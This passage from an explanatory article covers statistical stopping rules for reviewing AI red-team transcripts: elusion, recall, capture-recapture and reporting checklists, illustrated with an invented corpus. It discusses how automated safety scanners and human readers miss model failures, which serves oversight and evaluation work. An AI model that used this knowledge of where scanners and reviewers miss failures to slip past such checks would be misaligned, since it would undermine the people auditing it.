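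People can easily mistake low elusion for high recall. If 20 failures remain among the 18,830 transcripts, elusion is about 0.1% whether the scanner found 180 failures or only five. In the second case, recall would be 20%.

Sample sizes copied from other projects can mislead too. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" among legal teams on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the invented corpus, two percent of the unflagged transcripts would be 377, almost twice the total of 200 failures. They also calculate that estimating recall to within five points takes about 385 relevant documents, more than the invented corpus contains.

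*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may expose a major failure of a search but cannot guarantee its success. It also objects to checking only the machine-learning tools, since keyword searches and human review miss documents too.

### Readers' own misses

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every failure in the sample. If they missed 30%, as people did when searching pictures for rare tools, a sample of 300 would be equivalent to only 210. The bound would rise to 3/210, or 1.4%, which allows up to 269 missed failures and a recall as low as 40%.

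The sample also can't reveal failures that readers overlooked among the flagged transcripts, because it excludes those transcripts. Planting known failures in both groups would help measure both kinds of miss.

Lewis and colleagues distinguish stopping rules that assume every review decision is correct from those that assume only that the decisions on the random sample are correct. The second assumption is easier to meet. A team could have two of its best readers review each of the 300 transcripts, which would take 30 more hours.

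### Rules for when to stop

Some reviewers stop after a run of irrelevant documents. Others track how often they find new relevant ones. The knee method uses a bend in the curve of relevant documents found against documents read. Reviewers stop when they found relevant documents about six times as often before the bend as after it, provided they have read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 relevant ones.

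Suppose a ranked review of the invented corpus finds 150 failures in the first 600 transcripts and 10 in the next 600. The rate of discovery has fallen by a factor of 15, so the knee method would end the review with 160 of the 200 failures found. But the curve would look the same if the corpus held another 400 failures that the classifier could not recognise.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a test that does not depend on how well the classifier works. Reviewers switch from reading in ranked order to reading a random sample of the unread documents. They then calculate how many relevant documents must remain for recall to be below their target, and how likely the sample would be to contain as few as it did if that many remained. If that probability is below 5%, they end the review.

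In the invented corpus, the analysts have found 180 failures. They would miss a 95% recall target if at least 10 more remain, since 180 of 190 is just under 95%. To rule that out, they would need to read a sample of about 4,900 transcripts, which would take 490 hours, and find no failures in it. A 70% target would allow up to 77 missed failures, so a sample of about 710 transcripts with no failures would be enough.

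Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared this test with simpler rules on 21 sets of papers from finished reviews, with 100 runs on each set and a target of 95% recall. The "ranked" version of their test treats papers that reviewers have already read as if they were a random sample.

| Stopping rule | Average reading saved | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 41% | 39% |
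| Estimate the total from a first sample, then find 95% of it | Most often none | 40% |
| Random-sample test | 15% | 3% |
| Ranked version of the test | 17% | 1% |

The ranked version did well here, but it relies on the software putting relevant papers near the front. The software may not do that for a failure it has never learned to recognise, so the random test is safer for red-team transcripts. Both tests save the least reading when relevant documents are rare. In one set of 5,999 papers, reviewers had found 45 of the 47 relevant ones but still had to show that the 5,029 unread papers did not contain three more.

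Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes any stopping rule less reliable. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If reviewers stop at the fifth of ten randomly chosen documents, their average recall is only about 45%. Elusion tests have a similar problem. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained a failure, a single random sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. Analysts who drew up to five samples and stopped at the first clean one would have more than a 20% chance of finding a clean sample. They should choose the sample size in advance or combine the results of all the samples.

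The target method, another proposal by Cormack and Grossman, avoids this bias. Reviewers first read randomly chosen documents until they find ten relevant ones, then hide these from the ranking software and continue the ranked review until they have found all ten again. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) repeats the proof that this reaches 70% recall in at least 95% of cases, and extends it to other targets. The review can miss the 70% target only if all ten are among the first 70% of relevant documents in the ranking, which has a probability of about 0.7¹⁰, or 3%.

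In the invented corpus, finding ten failures by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts, which would take 100 hours. A 95% target would require 59 hidden failures, and finding that many would mean reading about 5,900 transcripts.

### Estimating misses from two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers who independently read the same transcripts can use the same calculation, called capture-recapture:

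estimated failures = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds they share

Suppose reviewers A and B both read the 1,170 flagged transcripts. A finds 150 failures and B finds 144, including 120 of the ones A found. B has found 80% of A's finds, so B's 144 are probably about 80% of the total, which gives an estimate of 180. Together they found 174, so both missed about six. The second reading takes another 117 hours, and the estimate doesn't cover the unflagged transcripts.

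The estimate is accurate only if a failure that one reader finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some failures are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose 130 of the 180 are obvious and 50 are subtle:

| | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 obvious failures | 124 | 124 | 118 |
| 50 subtle failures | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All 180 | 134 | 134 | 120 |

The formula now gives 134 × 134 / 120, or about 150. The two readers found 148 between them, so they appear to have missed two failures when they actually missed 32. Their finds would also overlap more if they discussed cases as they read or saw the same machine verdicts. If one reader concentrates on tool calls and the other on conversation, they will share few finds and the estimate can be too high.

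Two scanners have the same problem, especially two model judges with similar prompts. A high capture-recapture estimate is therefore a reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't prove that the review is complete, because both readers may miss the same things.

### Stopping for a count, a list or a decision

How much reading is enough depends on what the team needs to know. Analysts estimating the number of failures can stop when the range is narrow enough for their purpose, even if they have not found every failure. With 180 confirmed failures and up to 188 missed, the failure rate in the invented corpus is between 0.9% and 1.8%. If that range is too wide, reading more randomly selected unflagged transcripts will narrow it.

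A list of failure types requires only one good example of each. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, makes a similar argument about lawsuits, where lawyers need the information in the documents rather than every document that contains it. He tested this on 1,676 short prejudiced statements that an algorithm had sorted into 100 topics. A classifier missed 318 of them, but the statements it found covered all 100 topics.

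The result may not carry over to red-teaming. The classifier had trained on a random three-quarters of the statements, so it had probably already seen almost every topic. A scanner built to find hidden emails has not been set up to detect an invented dosage. To find new types of failure, analysts need to read unflagged transcripts at random and note when each new type appears. If 300 such reads reveal nothing new, any one missing type probably occurs in less than 1% of the unflagged transcripts. The rarer failure in the invented corpus, which has 10 instances, could still be among the missing types.

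One transcript may be enough for a release decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a patent examiner, who can reject an application after finding a single earlier document that describes the invention. The paper proposes continuing to read only while the expected benefit of the next document exceeds the cost of reading it.

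Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 1,000 patent cases, half of which had such a document. In one setting, their simplest rule stopped after an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule based on a recall target stopped after 2,148 documents and was right every time. They rate their own rule much higher, largely because of how they weighed correct decisions against reading effort. In that setting, a correct decision was never worth more than the effort of reading 800 documents.

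The harm from a wrong release could far outweigh the time spent reading a transcript. If the harm were equivalent to losing 10,000 working hours, a six-minute reading would be worthwhile even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a reason to delay. If it were equivalent to losing 100 hours, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 1,000. As with severity scores, the people responsible for the system should set these values before they see the results.

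Other release decisions depend on a threshold. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) studies stopping rules for reviews that assess whether a medical test is accurate enough to use. The better rule stops the review when the margin of error around the estimate no longer includes the threshold. Across 135 questions, its decisions matched those based on all the evidence 97% of the time for false positive rates, after finding only 31% of the relevant papers, and 93% of the time for sensitivity, after finding 42%.

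Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 2% of the transcripts contain the failure. The upper estimate of 1.8% is below that limit, so the analysts could stop after the sample of 300. But if readers missed 30% of the failures in that sample, the upper estimate would be 2.2%, and the analysts still couldn't tell whether the model meets the limit. With a limit of 1%, they couldn't tell in either case. The rate describes the attacks that red-teamers chose to make, which may be very different from what users will do.

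### What makes a finding usable

Finding a failure is of little use if nobody can act on it. After their study with students, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping companies. Each spent about an hour trying one or two attacks, reading some of the students' records and exploring those records on a dashboard. The practitioners asked for three kinds of information that a list of failures lacks.

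They wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what had failed. One asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" included. Their priorities also differed, so a single ranking would not have suited them all. One would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare, while another looked at severity before frequency. A third started with the most common type of failure and asked whether it came from the model or from a missing moderation filter.

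Some people want to be able to rerun attacks after a fix. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions, and another described a regular cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing. Park and colleagues suggest keeping the attacker's goal, every step of the attack, the relevant context and the reasons for the verdict. One rerun is not enough, because a model's responses vary between attempts. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time even without a fix. Teams should also try reworded versions, in case the fix blocks only the original text.

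**Checks on the auditing tools.** The practitioners wanted to know when the program that suggests attacks was last updated and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. One said that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". Park and colleagues point out that failures could fall because the detector changed rather than because the model improved, so teams need to record the version of every tool. Dubois and colleagues also advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes. To compare two releases fairly, a team could run the same scanner version on both sets of transcripts.

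Four people from one industry cannot represent everyone who uses red-team results, and the interviews do not show whether better records lead to more fixes. But a team can meet most of their requests by saving information it already has.

### What a review report should state

Reports often leave out how reviewers decided to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 research reviews in which software excluded papers that nobody read. Of these, 57 did not state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations.

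In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) recommend that review teams state how confident they are that they reached a given recall, even if they stopped because they ran out of time or money.

The table adapts this advice to red-teaming, with figures from the invented corpus where they apply.

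| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Who attacked, which methods they used, which harms they tried to cause and which harms nobody tried |
| Target | The model's version, settings, instructions and tools |
| Corpus | 20,000 transcripts, what counts as one transcript, and what the analysts removed |
| Definitions | The version of the codebook, and any labels that date from an older version |
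| Scanners | The version of each model and prompt, the threshold for a flag, the validation results, and how many transcripts the judge refused to assess |
| What people read | 1,170 flagged transcripts and 300 random unflagged ones, how many readers each had, and whether readers saw the scanner's verdict |
| What nobody read | 18,530 transcripts, or 93% of the corpus |
| Findings | 180 confirmed failures by type and severity, with any unresolved disagreements |
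| Possible misses | Up to 188 more among the unflagged transcripts, and recall of at least 49%, with 95% confidence if readers missed nothing |
| Reader errors | The share of planted failures that readers missed |
| Stopping | The rule, when the team chose it, and whether time ran out first |
| AI assistance | Which attacks, labels and text a model wrote, and what people changed |
| Reruns | The steps of each important attack, and how often it worked before and after the fix |
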